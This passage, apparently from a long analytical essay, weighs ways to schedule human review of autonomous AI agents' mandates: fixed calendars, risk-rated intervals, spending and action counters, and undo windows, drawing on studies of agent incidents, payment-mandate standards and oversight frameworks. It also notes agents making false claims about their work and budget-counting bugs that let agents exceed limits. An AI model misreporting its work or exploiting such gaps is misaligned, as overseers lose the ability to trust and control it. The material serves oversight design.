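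Users often make a small change to their old password, such as raising a number by one or swapping a letter for a similar-looking symbol. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that learned which changes were most common and tried them in an efficient order. For about 17% of the accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. When the program could test guesses against the scrambled password file, it found about 41% of the new passwords within three seconds each. The sample left out accounts for which no earlier password could be recovered, so the figures probably overstate how predictable passwords were across the whole university. Even so, the rule was a regular chore for everyone and often failed to shut out the intruder.

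The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since rejected scheduled password changes. Its 2017 guidelines advised against them, and the current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025), prohibits organisations that follow it from requiring them. These organisations must instead force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

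Part of this failure could easily recur with mandates. A manager who copies last quarter's mandate and changes only the date has done much the same as an employee who changes "Summer1" to "Summer2". A new password is always weaker for resembling the old one, but an unchanged mandate may be exactly right if the manager has checked the agent's work. The value of a renewal lies in that check, and whether managers keep making it when requests come often is a separate question.

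A password change can also come too late. Someone who steals a password can copy a mailbox in minutes, so a change 45 days later, the average wait under a 90-day rule, may achieve little, however strong the new password is. Many of a buying agent's mistakes do their damage more slowly. If the agent keeps stocking a floor that the company has closed, the waste grows every week, and a review can still prevent further waste.

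NIST's replacement rule also depends on evidence turning up in some other way. Organisations can compare passwords with lists of stolen ones and watch for logins from unusual places, but they have no comparable list of outdated mandates. If a company signs a contract with another wholesaler and nobody tells the agent, the agent's orders look normal, and the evidence may appear only when a manager reviews the mandate. The password case is therefore a strong argument against renewals that consist only of a signature, but a much weaker one against scheduled reviews.

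### The date as an outer limit

Defenders of a fixed calendar can accept most of the objections and still keep the date. They can let risk, spending or a return deadline bring a renewal forward, as long as nothing can delay it past a fixed limit. For example, the buying agent's mandate might come up for renewal after $20,000 of spending or after a month, whichever is sooner. It would then come up within a month even if someone misjudged the risk or the agent spent too little to reach the threshold.

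Under the EU's rule, a bank can already require authentication before the 180 days are up if it has objective, documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access. The EBA cited this power as one reason it considered the longer period safe. It also rejected a proposal to let each customer choose the interval, partly because some might choose one too long for the risk.

A fixed calendar can have a longer interval when it serves as an outer limit alongside other triggers than when it works alone, and the square-root rule gives a rough idea of how much longer. Suppose the other triggers catch nine out of ten of the buying agent's deviations as soon as they begin. The calendar then has to catch only a tenth as many, and its best interval rises from 4.5 days to about 14. If the triggers catch 99 out of 100, it rises to about 45 days. On these figures, a quarterly limit would be ideal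 only if the other triggers missed no more than about one deviation in 400.

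## The case for intervals set by risk

A manager who reviews all agents at the same interval often spends most of the review time on agents that could do little harm. Suppose a company has ten ordinary buying agents whose deviations cost $500 a day each, and an eleventh whose deviations cost $50,000 a day. If the manager has time for eleven reviews a week and gives each agent one, the company loses about $3,850 a day to deviations, $3,500 of it from the eleventh agent.

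The manager can reduce losses by redistributing the same eleven reviews. An agent that gets f reviews a day loses rh/(2f) a day to deviations, so an extra review saves most where rh/f² is largest. Moving reviews to those agents reduces total losses until rh/f² is equal for all agents, which happens when each agent's share of the reviews is proportional to √(rh). The eleventh agent then gets 5.5 reviews a week, and each of the others gets one roughly every 13 days. Losses fall to about $1,270 a day, a third of what they were.

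The main argument for setting intervals by risk is that reviewers have limited attention, which should go where a deviation is more likely or would do more harm. This requires someone to be able to tell which agents pose more risk. The company can rate the risk of a job before assigning it, or adjust the rating as it sees how the agent behaves.

### Rating the job in advance

Suppose the company is pleased with its buying agent and moves it from stationery to supplier contracts, where a deviation costs $50,000 a day. The agent hasn't changed, but under the square-root rule its renewal interval should drop from 4.5 days to about 11 hours. The company can calculate the new interval before the agent signs anything.

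The rating can be quite rough. An interval that is off by a factor of two adds only 25% to the total cost, and the ideal interval varies with the square root of the harm. One interval can therefore serve agents whose deviations differ in cost by a factor of 16. With $100 reviews and a deviation every 50 days, three levels are enough to cover almost anything a buying agent might do:

| Level | Cost of a deviation, per day | Renewal interval |
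|---|---|---|
| Low | $50 to $800 | 7 days |
| Medium | $800 to $12,800 | 1.8 days |
| High | $12,800 to $204,800 | 11 hours |

An 11-hour interval is awkward in practice because somebody would have to renew the mandate twice a day, including weekends, which might defeat the purpose of using an agent. Shrinking the mandate is often a better response to a high rating. If the agent can sign only contracts that could cost the company at most $5,000 a day, the ideal interval rises to about a day and a half, and the minimum total cost falls from $447 a day to $141.

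A company can also tie the level to facts that are hard to dispute. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may share agreed rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet under no common authority. These tiers are meant to help organisations choose controls, but they would also work for setting review dates. For example, a buying agent moves up a tier when it starts negotiating with suppliers' own agents, regardless of its manager's opinion of it.

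A rating made in advance can't reflect how well this particular agent does the job. The people supervising it also lack information at that stage. According to *Hedwig* (2026), which describes an oversight system for coding agents, developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time. The system's designers therefore want the agent to learn when to involve developers by observing how they respond to it.

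### Letting conduct change the rating

An agent that has made one mistake may soon make another. In one log that Yan and colleagues examined, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had located it. Three minutes later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, even though it had inspected the code that contained it. An agent reuses its own output as it works, so an early false statement can mislead it later.

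Yan and colleagues represent this with a *Hawkes process*, a type of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. In its simplest form:

rate now = base rate + the sum, over past incidents, of jump × e^(−time since the incident ÷ memory)

Each incident raises the expected rate of further ones, and the increase fades with time. The researchers track false claims about the project separately from invalid actions, and incidents of either kind can raise the rate of both.

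For the buying agent, suppose the usual rate of 0.02 deviations a day jumps to 0.08 after a deviation, and that the memory is ten days. The square-root rule then gives an interval of 2.2 days straight after the deviation, 3.1 days ten days later, and 4.2 days after a month without another. (These numbers are invented, and treating the rate as constant within each interval is a simplification.)

The full model also includes the supervisor's decisions. When a human directs the work, that person chooses the next action and how much effort to spend checking the AI's contributions. The AI chooses its own actions when it runs alone, with only light automatic checks. The human also controls how urgently to take over or hand control back to the AI. Checking and handovers both cost money. A recent cluster of incidents can justify close checking even after the work looks fine again, and a quiet spell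 can justify returning control to the AI.

Yan and colleagues based their finding that past incidents help predict new ones on two sets of records. The first contained 163 sessions by coding agents in five software repositories. They fitted their models on 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. The second contained 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals and constraints. For each set, they compared a model that used past incidents with one that had the same background information but no incident history.

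On the coding sessions, history improved the prediction of when incidents would happen by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, and 10 nats spread over 52 incidents means the model gave about 21% more likelihood per incident to what happened. For timing and type together, the gain was 15.3 nats (6.1 to 25.2). On the benchmark, the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

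The evidence is real but limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one incident, and history made predictions slightly worse in one of the five repositories. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the 95% intervals included zero. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and point out that a hard task can produce a cluster of errors without one causing the next. This last point matters less to a manager, because a run of mistakes is a reason to check the agent sooner, whatever caused it.

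The timescale is a bigger problem for setting renewal intervals. For the coding sessions, Yan and colleagues fixed the model's memory at between 0.8 and 3.2 minutes. Even at 3.2 minutes, less than 1% of an incident's effect remains after a quarter of an hour. The results therefore support watching a coding agent closely for a few minutes after an error, but they don't show whether a buying agent that misreads a price list in March is more likely to go wrong in April.

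The supervision policy was tested only in simulation, using a score that combines the quality of the work with all the costs (higher is better). When the AI started in control, a policy that learned when to switch control scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over. The simulation assumed that checking makes follow-on incidents rarer and that the supervisor sees each incident when it happens. A manager who learns of a bad order only at the next review is in a much worse position.

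The right amount of supervision also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human directed the work 46% of the time under the standard settings, but only 1% when incidents were half as contagious and 74% when they were 1.5 times as contagious. A company would need to know how contagious its own agent's mistakes were before copying such a policy.

### Authority that shrinks between renewals

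A change in an agent's conduct or circumstances can alter what it may do without waiting for the next renewal. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that the principal set the most the agent may ever do, and that the system work out how much authority within that limit current evidence justifies.

The system collects evidence, such as test results, monitoring data and the state of the services the agent relies on. It keeps only evidence that is valid (genuine and in date) and applicable to present conditions. That evidence supports claims about the agent, for example that it uses its tools reliably. The principal's policy converts those claims into permissions, spending limits and approval requirements. These limits tighten when a claim loses its support and can loosen again when new evidence arrives, but never beyond the ceiling.

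Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If markets suddenly become turbulent, its test results no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might lower the agent's trading limits, require a human to approve its orders, or let it only make recommendations. The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent got permission for an order under version 41 but a lower limit has since created version 42, the system rejects the queued order and the agent must ask again.

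For the buying agent, this would work mainly by reducing h. If its supplier data became unreliable, the agent would lose its authority over contracts and go back to buying only stationery, and its ideal interval would return to 4.5 days. Somebody would still have to decide from time to time whether the ceiling is right.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. Authority shrank and recovered as intended, and the system rejected out-of-date orders. This suggests that the mechanism can work in one setting. No one yet knows whether agents do less harm under such a system, and the answer will depend on how good the evidence is.

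### Yearly review in research on human subjects

American research institutions already set renewal intervals by risk. Under a federal policy known as the Common Rule, a committee called an institutional review board must approve much of the research that involves people and review it again while it continues. For research that goes before the full board, the regulation, as J. J. Keller reproduces it, requires reviews at "intervals appropriate to the degree of risk" and at least once a year. The board can review a dangerous drug trial every three months, but it can't let the trial run for two years without a review.

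The 2018 revision, which took effect in January 2019, removed continuing review for much low-risk work. The *2018 Requirements FAQs* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explain that studies eligible for a lighter, "expedited" review no longer need continuing review unless the board decides otherwise. Studies that have only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left are also exempt. When HHS was considering this second exemption, it argued that the change would let boards "focus attention on higher risk protocols", which is the same argument as the one about the eleven agents.

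The best evidence about the results comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which audits its own research. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) compares audits from 107 to 109 of the department's facilities between 2016 and 2024. The middle column below is for 2018, the last full year before the change.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
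| Audited studies that needed continuing review | 83.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Serious, unexpected harms caused by research, per 100 audited studies | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Consent forms missing or unsigned | 29 of 89,024 | 85 of 82,849 | 84 of 71,724 |
| Required privacy authorisations missing | 0.56% | 0.66% | 0.85% |
| Studies that carried on after their review had lapsed | 0 of 3,162 | 3 of 3,035 | 2 of 1,501 |

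The share of studies needing continuing review fell by almost half, and serious harms showed no significant trend. But consent failures, missing privacy authorisations and work during a lapse all rose between 2016 and 2024. Tsan attributed these increases largely to the revision rather than to the COVID-19 pandemic, because the problems continued after 2022.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Most of the rise in missing consent forms had happened by 2018, before the new rule applied, and the trend in lapses is based on only 12 cases in nine years, three of them in 2018. The rise in missing privacy authorisations is better evidence, though it also began before the change. The figures combine all audited studies, so they can't show whether studies that lost their yearly review did worse than the rest. They also don't prove that the change was harmless, because the rate of serious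 harm varied threefold from year to year, enough to hide a modest increase.

Researchers could examine this question only because the department's auditors check every consent form each year and every study once every three years, whether or not a board reviews it. Elsewhere, Tsan told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, most people "don't conduct audits and assume that everything is fine". A company that stops reviewing its low-risk agents should likewise audit a few at random, because otherwise it won't find out if the rating was wrong.

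Reviews can also have uses that people notice only after the reviews stop. One specialist told Melinda Young, another journalist, that many institutions had relied on continuing review to collect yearly conflict-of-interest disclosures and needed a new procedure when it ended. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Continuing Review* page describes replacing part of the old process with a simple yearly email to check whether the study is still running. A similar email about each low-risk buying agent would at least turn up the agents that everybody had forgotten.

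### How much a clean record proves

A short clean record is weak evidence that an agent needs less frequent review, though managers naturally want to cut back after one. Suppose the buying agent has gone 60 days without a deviation. If the chance of a deviation on any day is p, the chance of 60 clean days is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, the record is consistent with a deviation rate of almost 5% a day. The company originally estimated 2%, and an agent with that rate would go 60 days without a deviation about 30% of the time.

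A longer clean record justifies a longer interval, but the interval grows slowly. After 300 clean days, the upper limit falls to 1% a day, half the original estimate. A cautious manager who uses that limit in the square-root rule can extend the interval from 4.5 days to only 6.3.

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If the agent now handles contracts and signs a ruinous one about once every 1,000 days, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. Yet the agent has a 94% chance of getting through its first 60 days without signing one. To show with 95% confidence that it signs such contracts less than once in 1,000 days, the company would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every deviation, so the real evidence is weaker.

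Defenders of risk-based intervals can accept all this and still make limited use of the record. A clean record is decent evidence about small, frequent mistakes, so it can lower the company's estimate of r, but it is no reason to lower h, which depends on what the agent could do. The company can also collect evidence faster by testing the agent on thousands of simulated orders, as long as the simulation resembles the real work.

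People become more willing to let agents act without approval as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

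This is reassuring about programmers at their desks, but less so about an operations manager who checks a buying agent once a week and can't interrupt it halfway through a bad order. Everyone in this comparison had joined within about five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged around five a day and was not a typical user. Some of them may simply have changed a default setting they disliked. The figures cover only what users did, so they don't show whether the agents' performance justified the extra trust. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so at least there the extra trust accompanied better results.

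Anthropic also found that, among its customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and approving every step of a long job is impractical. Still, if companies don't deliberately direct supervision toward risk, it may end up concentrated on the easy work.

Developers ask for more than a good record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 66% of the responses about what would justify more autonomy mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent or being able to see or reverse its actions. Limits and reversibility can reduce the harm from a mistake that the agent's record gave no reason to expect.

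### Stale ratings and interested raters

A track record belongs to a particular version of an agent. If the company's software provider replaces the underlying model, the agent keeps its name and job, but the 60 clean days came from a system the company no longer uses. In Shajari's terms, a test of version 17 can be valid evidence without being applicable to version 18. New tools, memory or instructions can also make earlier evidence inapplicable.

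The obvious reply is to rate the agent again after any important change. Research ethics has the same safeguard. At the University of Pittsburgh, researchers whose study has been released from continuing review must still get approval before changing it. Shajari describes several options for the company while it waits for new evidence: limit the agent to recommendations until it passes new tests, keep only the powers whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the old tests explicitly covered this kind of change. A new model or access to credit should trigger this process, but a new invoice template shouldn't.

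Re-rating is the right policy, but it makes a track record a much weaker reason for longer intervals. If the model changes every 60 days and the count of clean days restarts each time, the company can't use the record alone to rule out a deviation rate below about 5% a day, however many years the agent has worked there. The agent's renewal interval would then have to depend mostly on the job's stakes and on any tests the company runs after each update.

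The other weakness is that the person choosing the risk rating may be the one who wants fewer reviews. The operations manager does the reviewing, likes the agent, and would rather spend the time on something else. Rating risk is hard even for disinterested people. US regulations define minimal risk by comparison with the harms of daily life and routine medical examinations, and *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* reports that reviewers found the rules "vague and difficult" to apply. Partly for that reason, some minimal-risk studies went to the full board unnecessarily. Reviewers who answer for the outcome may therefore err towards caution, but a manager trying to save time has an incentive to rate the risk too low.

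So someone other than the manager should set the level, perhaps someone in the finance department, which would have to pay for a bad contract. It would also be better to require written reasons for giving an agent a longer interval, but not for a shorter one. Under the 2018 revision, as Michigan State University explains, boards must instead document a decision to keep continuing review where the rules no longer require it, so the cautious choice takes more work. In Earned Authority, a proposal by Zhang and Zhang that Shajari discusses, an agent's authority can shrink freely below a fixed ceiling but can grow only when specified evidence supports it.

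The risk levels also need a review date. The revised US rules require HHS to re-evaluate the list of studies eligible for expedited review at least every eight years. That may be often enough for surveys and blood samples, but a company whose agents get new models and tools several times a year would have to revisit its levels far more often. The simplest way to ensure this is to set a fixed date for each review.

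## The case for counting consequences instead of days

A calendar interval covers more activity when an agent speeds up. Suppose the operations manager renews the buying agent's mandate every 4.5 days while the agent commits $2,000 a day, so each review covers $9,000 of orders. The company then opens two new sites, and the agent commits $6,000 a day. Each review now covers $27,000, although nobody decided to let the agent commit three times as much between reviews. If the mandate instead expires after every $9,000 committed, renewal comes every 4.5 days at the old pace and every 1.5 days at the new one.

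The main argument for this rule is that the amount an agent does in a day varies widely. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget. A single instruction from an analyst can lead to hundreds of calls within seconds, as the agent pauses campaigns, changes bids and moves money. The paper uses this example to argue against requiring approval for each action, and recommends limits on budget and targets that the receiving service enforces. The same speed is a problem for renewal by calendar, because an agent could make many thousands of calls between even daily renewals.

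The obvious thing to count for a buying agent is the money it spends. A company could count records changed for an agent that maintains a customer database, messages sent for one that answers email, or steps taken for one that works through long tasks.

### What a spending limit gains

The square-root rule works in dollars as well as in days. On the buying agent's figures, a deviation begins about once per $100,000 committed and wastes 25 cents of every dollar the agent commits until somebody finds it. With reviews at $100 each:

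interval = √(2 × 100 / (0.00001 × 0.25)) ≈ $8,900

That is 4.5 days of spending at $2,000 a day. If spending triples, deviations begin three times as often and each wastes three times as much per day, so the best interval between reviews falls to a third as many days. A company that kept to 4.5 days would pay about $224 a day for reviews and deviations, compared with $134 under the spending limit.

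The gain is smaller if the pace swings around a steady average. Suppose the agent commits $500 a day for half the year and $3,500 a day for the other half. The best single calendar interval is 3.6 days, at a total cost of $56 a day. Under a $9,000 spending limit, renewal comes every 18 days in the quiet half and every 2.6 days in the busy half, and the total cost is $45 a day, so the calendar costs 25% more. In general, the ratio of the calendar's cost to the spending limit's cost is the square root of the average squared pace, divided by the average pace. The more erratic the agent's pace, the more a spending limit saves. For an agent with a fairly even workload, the saving may not justify the trouble of setting up a meter.

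A better reason to count dollars is that it limits how much the agent can commit without a human decision. If the agent starts mistaking cases for single boxes across the whole stockroom, it might commit $20,000 a day. A $9,000 limit would stop it in about 11 hours, whereas renewal every 4.5 days could let it commit $90,000 before anybody looked. The limit holds however fast the agent works, and it doesn't depend on the company's estimates of r and h.

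The arithmetic assumes that deviations come from the agent's own activity. Some do, such as a misread price list, but others begin outside it, as when the company closes a floor. If every deviation began outside the agent's activity, tripling the pace would triple the waste from each one but not their number, and the best interval would be 2.6 days. The $9,000 limit would then trigger renewal too early and the 4.5-day calendar would trigger it too late, and each would cost about 15% more than the minimum. A spending limit therefore has a clear advantage over a calendar for catching an agent's mistakes, but not for catching a mandate that has gone out of date.

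### When one wrong step spoils the rest

Steps are a natural unit when each piece of work depends on the one before. If the buying agent misreads the stock levels while preparing a large order, its demand estimate, choice of suppliers and final order will all be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues' *When Should Users Check?* works out where a user should check a task like this. It covers checks within one task, not renewal of a mandate, but it gives an unusually full account of how to space human checks by activity.

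Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same routine. They checked the result and, if it was wrong, went back to the last step they knew was right. From there they inspected one step at a time until they found the first mistake, then told the agent how to correct it. The agent redid that step and everything after it. Checking less often therefore saves time on confirming results, but leaves more steps to search and redo when something goes wrong.

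In the model, step m succeeds with probability p(m) if everything before it was right, and an error makes all later steps wrong. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [inspect(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. V(i) is the expected time to finish from step i if the user picks the best next check, which is the smallest T(i, j) over all later steps j. The probability that the first error occurs at step m is the probability that every step from i+1 to m−1 succeeded, multiplied by 1 − p(m). After a correction, the expected remaining time is V(m−1), because only the steps before the error are certain and the redone steps could go wrong again.

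The formula for an early step depends on the values for later ones, so the calculation works backwards from the last step. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. They set the time for confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step at one unit each. They leave out the time spent explaining corrections, since the user must correct every error whatever the schedule.

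If the first four steps are known to be right, the only remaining check is after step 5. It takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance that the user must also inspect the step, have it redone and face the same situation again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives about 1.5. If only three steps are known to be right, the user could check after step 4, for an expected total of 3.1, or wait until after step 5, for a total of 2.4. Waiting is better. Continuing back to the start gives:

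| Steps known to be right | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

A user starting from scratch should therefore check after step 2, which covers the two unreliable steps, and again after step 5, which covers the three more reliable ones. By the same formula, checking after every step would take 9.0 units and checking only at the end would take 9.7.

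The clustering is easier to see in a longer simulation of 16 steps. When Zhou and colleagues made steps 6 to 9 less reliable than the rest, the best schedule had more checks among those steps. They also varied the reliability of all the steps together. At 70% or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step, and at 99% it had only one, at the end.

A company could borrow this idea by making some kinds of work use up the mandate faster, so that renewal comes sooner. For instance, each dollar committed to a new supplier might count as three towards the $9,000, on the assumption that the agent makes more mistakes with suppliers it has never used. The company should base such weights on the agent's actual errors, because intuition can mislead. Many participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered online shopping trivial and expected it to need few checks, although agents often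 failed at it.

### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and cooked in the video game *Overcooked* (16 steps). Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model put them and once with a single check at the end.

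The model's schedule cut the average time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was about 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for cooking. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

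Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

This is good evidence that people supervising an error-prone agent do better with a few checks along the way than with one at the end. The size of the saving is less certain, because the researchers planted an error in all six trials they compared. (A seventh trial had no error, so that participants would not always expect one.) At the success rates they assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no errors, and extra checks on those would only add time. A more reliable agent would shrink the saving further.

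The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with checking after every step, which is the comparison most relevant to renewing too often. Zhou and colleagues tested frequent checking only in a computer simulation, which placed checks at random. Checking too rarely led to a lot of repeated work, and checking too often wasted time on confirmation. The model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one. But the model assumes that every check finds any error present, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a manager who checks ten times as often may examine each order less carefully.

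Applying the result to a mandate raises a further problem because the model counts only the user's time. It treats putting the wrong socks in a cart as equal to sending $5,000 to the wrong supplier if both take equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk when weighing an error, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The formula could accommodate this, but the 13.54% would then be a poor guide to the result.

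### Authority that runs out with use

Software designers already build authority that ends after a certain amount of use. Surapani and colleagues include maximum-use limits among the defences against stale authority. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a system in which each approval creates a record with a start time, an end time and a fixed number of uses. If the agent asks again under the same approval, it gets the existing record back, not a new set of uses. An agent with approval for five orders this week can't get a sixth by retrying the request or opening another session.

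*Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, counts tool calls, dollars and tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). The run stops when any limited amount reaches zero. An agent that passes work to a helper must give the helper part of its own budget, so the two can't both use the same allowance.

A count limits an agent reliably only if the code that keeps it is correct. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so splitting a budget could increase the original agent's allowance. It also kept running after the dollar budget was gone. The next version fixed both faults. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap between agents, where two agents with separate allowances can buy two items for a task that calls for one. A shared count prevents this, so a company with several buying agents should give them a single $9,000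 budget if that is the most it wants to commit between reviews.

For agents that shop, these limits are set out in detail in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for proving that an agent has permission to pay. Google released version 0.2 as it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The new version supports payments when the user is absent, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. FIDO announced its own plans on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A FIDO working group will draw on AP2 to write specifications for purchases by agents, so the details may change.

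AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user signs an "open" mandate stating these conditions and leaves. When the agent finds tickets, it creates a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the businesses that handle the payment check it against the open one.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* would suit the buying agent well. The settings in the right-hand column are invented:

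| AP2 limit | What it restricts | Setting for the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Each payment | Up to $1,500 |
| Budget | All payments together | $9,000 |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | On demand, up to 60 times |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive money | Approved suppliers |
| Expiry | How long the mandate lasts | 30 days |

Before each payment, the verifying software adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under the mandate and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the budget. If the buying agent has spent $8,800, a $300 order fails, and the company has to sign a new mandate before the agent can place it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code rather than a language model to do this check, so an agent can't persuade the software to let it exceed the limit.

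But AP2 doesn't require a company to set a budget, a maximum number of payments or an expiry date. It recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate for a pair of $199 trainers lasts an hour. That works for a single purchase, but restocking never finishes, so the advice leaves the length of the mandate as open as OpenAI's shutdown timer does. It also leaves open how large the budget should be.

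A total of payments can also lag behind what the agent has committed to spend. If the agent signs a year-long contract at $500 a month, it has committed $6,000, but the total will show only $500 after the first month. The agent's limit should apply to the full $6,000 on the day it signs.

The company must also decide when the count goes back to zero. Dakota, which offers payment mandates for agents, used to make customers cancel a mandate and create a new one to change a limit. This unintentionally gave the agent a fresh budget. Customers can now amend the mandate and keep the count, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left if the limit rises to 20,000. It makes sense to keep the count after any change that doesn't involve a review. At a renewal the count can restart from zero, because the manager has looked at what the agent spent.

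A budget that refills by itself is useful for catching a surge in spending, but it doesn't make anyone renew the mandate. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes such a budget for agents that occasionally need extra access. Each grant of access draws on the budget, which refills steadily up to a maximum, and a request that exceeds what is left goes to the owner. Suppose the buying agent had a $9,000 budget that refilled at $2,000 a day. If the agent spent $6,000 a day, the budget would run out in a little over two days, and the company would notice the surge. If the agent spent only $2,000 a day, the budget would never run out, so the agent could keep buying for a closed floor indefinitely.

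### Flight hours, flights and months

Aircraft parts have long been subject to inspection after a certain number of flight hours, flights or months, whichever comes first, because a part may deteriorate in more than one way. Running time wears out an engine, each pressurised flight strains the fuselage, and corrosion continues while the aircraft sits in a hangar. An aircraft that hops between islands makes far more flights per flight hour than one that crosses oceans, so an airline that counted only hours would inspect the island-hopping aircraft's fuselage too seldom.

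US rules require many small aircraft that carry paying passengers to be inspected every 100 flight hours as well as every year. The operator may fly up to ten hours past the 100 to reach a place that can do the inspection, but the extra hours come off the next 100. A company could treat its buying agent the same way. If finishing an open order takes the agent $400 over its $9,000 limit, the company can let it finish and give it $8,600 next time.

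The comparison with aircraft supports using several meters, but it can't be used to set the limit for each one. Aircraft engineers use tests and long service records to estimate how many flights a part will survive. No company has comparable records of how often buying agents go wrong per thousand dollars spent or per hundred messages.

### What a spending limit misses

Some of the worst things a buying agent could do cost almost nothing. It could email one supplier's confidential prices to another, or place a $20 order whose terms stop the company from buying elsewhere. A spending limit wouldn't bring either to anyone's attention. Limiting the number of messages would help a little, since each message could reveal something, but a harmful email would count no more toward the limit than any other. There is also no obvious way to measure a supplier's loss of patience.

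Worse, some deviations delay the review that should catch them. If the agent wrongly concludes that the stockroom is full and cuts its orders to $500 a day, its mandate comes up for renewal after 18 days instead of 4.5. An agent that stops buying altogether never reaches its limit, which is the main reason to keep a fixed date by which renewal must happen.

Supporters of counting can reply by counting more things. The buying agent's mandate might run out after $9,000, 60 orders, 200 messages to suppliers, three new suppliers or 30 days, whichever comes first. To catch under-ordering, the company can also bring renewal forward if a week's spending falls below half its usual level. These additions deal with an agent that does too little and with many of the mistakes that involve little spending, but not with a single disastrous email, which calls for limits on what the agent may send.

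More limits also mean more renewals. If the company sets each limit at the level that would be ideal on its own, the first one reached will often trigger a renewal too soon. Setting one main limit at its ideal level and the others well above normal use works better. If the main limit is $9,000 and the agent usually places about 30 orders before reaching it, a second limit of 60 orders will take effect only when the average order falls below half its normal size.

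Renewals that follow activity are harder to plan for, and they bunch together when the company is busiest. A warning at $7,000 gives the manager a day's notice when the agent commits $2,000 a day, but only eight hours when it commits $6,000. At that pace, a mandate renewed at six on Friday evening runs out at six on Sunday morning. The company can pay someone to be on call, approve a larger budget for weekends, or let the agent sit idle until Monday, which is usually the right choice for stationery and gloves.

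## The case for renewing before actions become irreversible

A review is most useful while the company can still reverse the agent's actions. Suppose the buying agent orders 4,000 boxes of gloves instead of 400, and its suppliers let the company cancel any order free of charge for three days. If the manager spots the mistake in that time, the company can cancel the order. After that, the manager can still stop the agent from repeating the mistake, but the company has to pay for the gloves.

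Supporters of this approach therefore set the interval by the undo window. The order most at risk is one that the agent places just after a renewal. It goes unexamined for a whole interval, and then the manager needs time to find it and cancel it. All of this has to fit inside the window:

renewal interval + time to review + time to undo ≤ shortest undo window that matters

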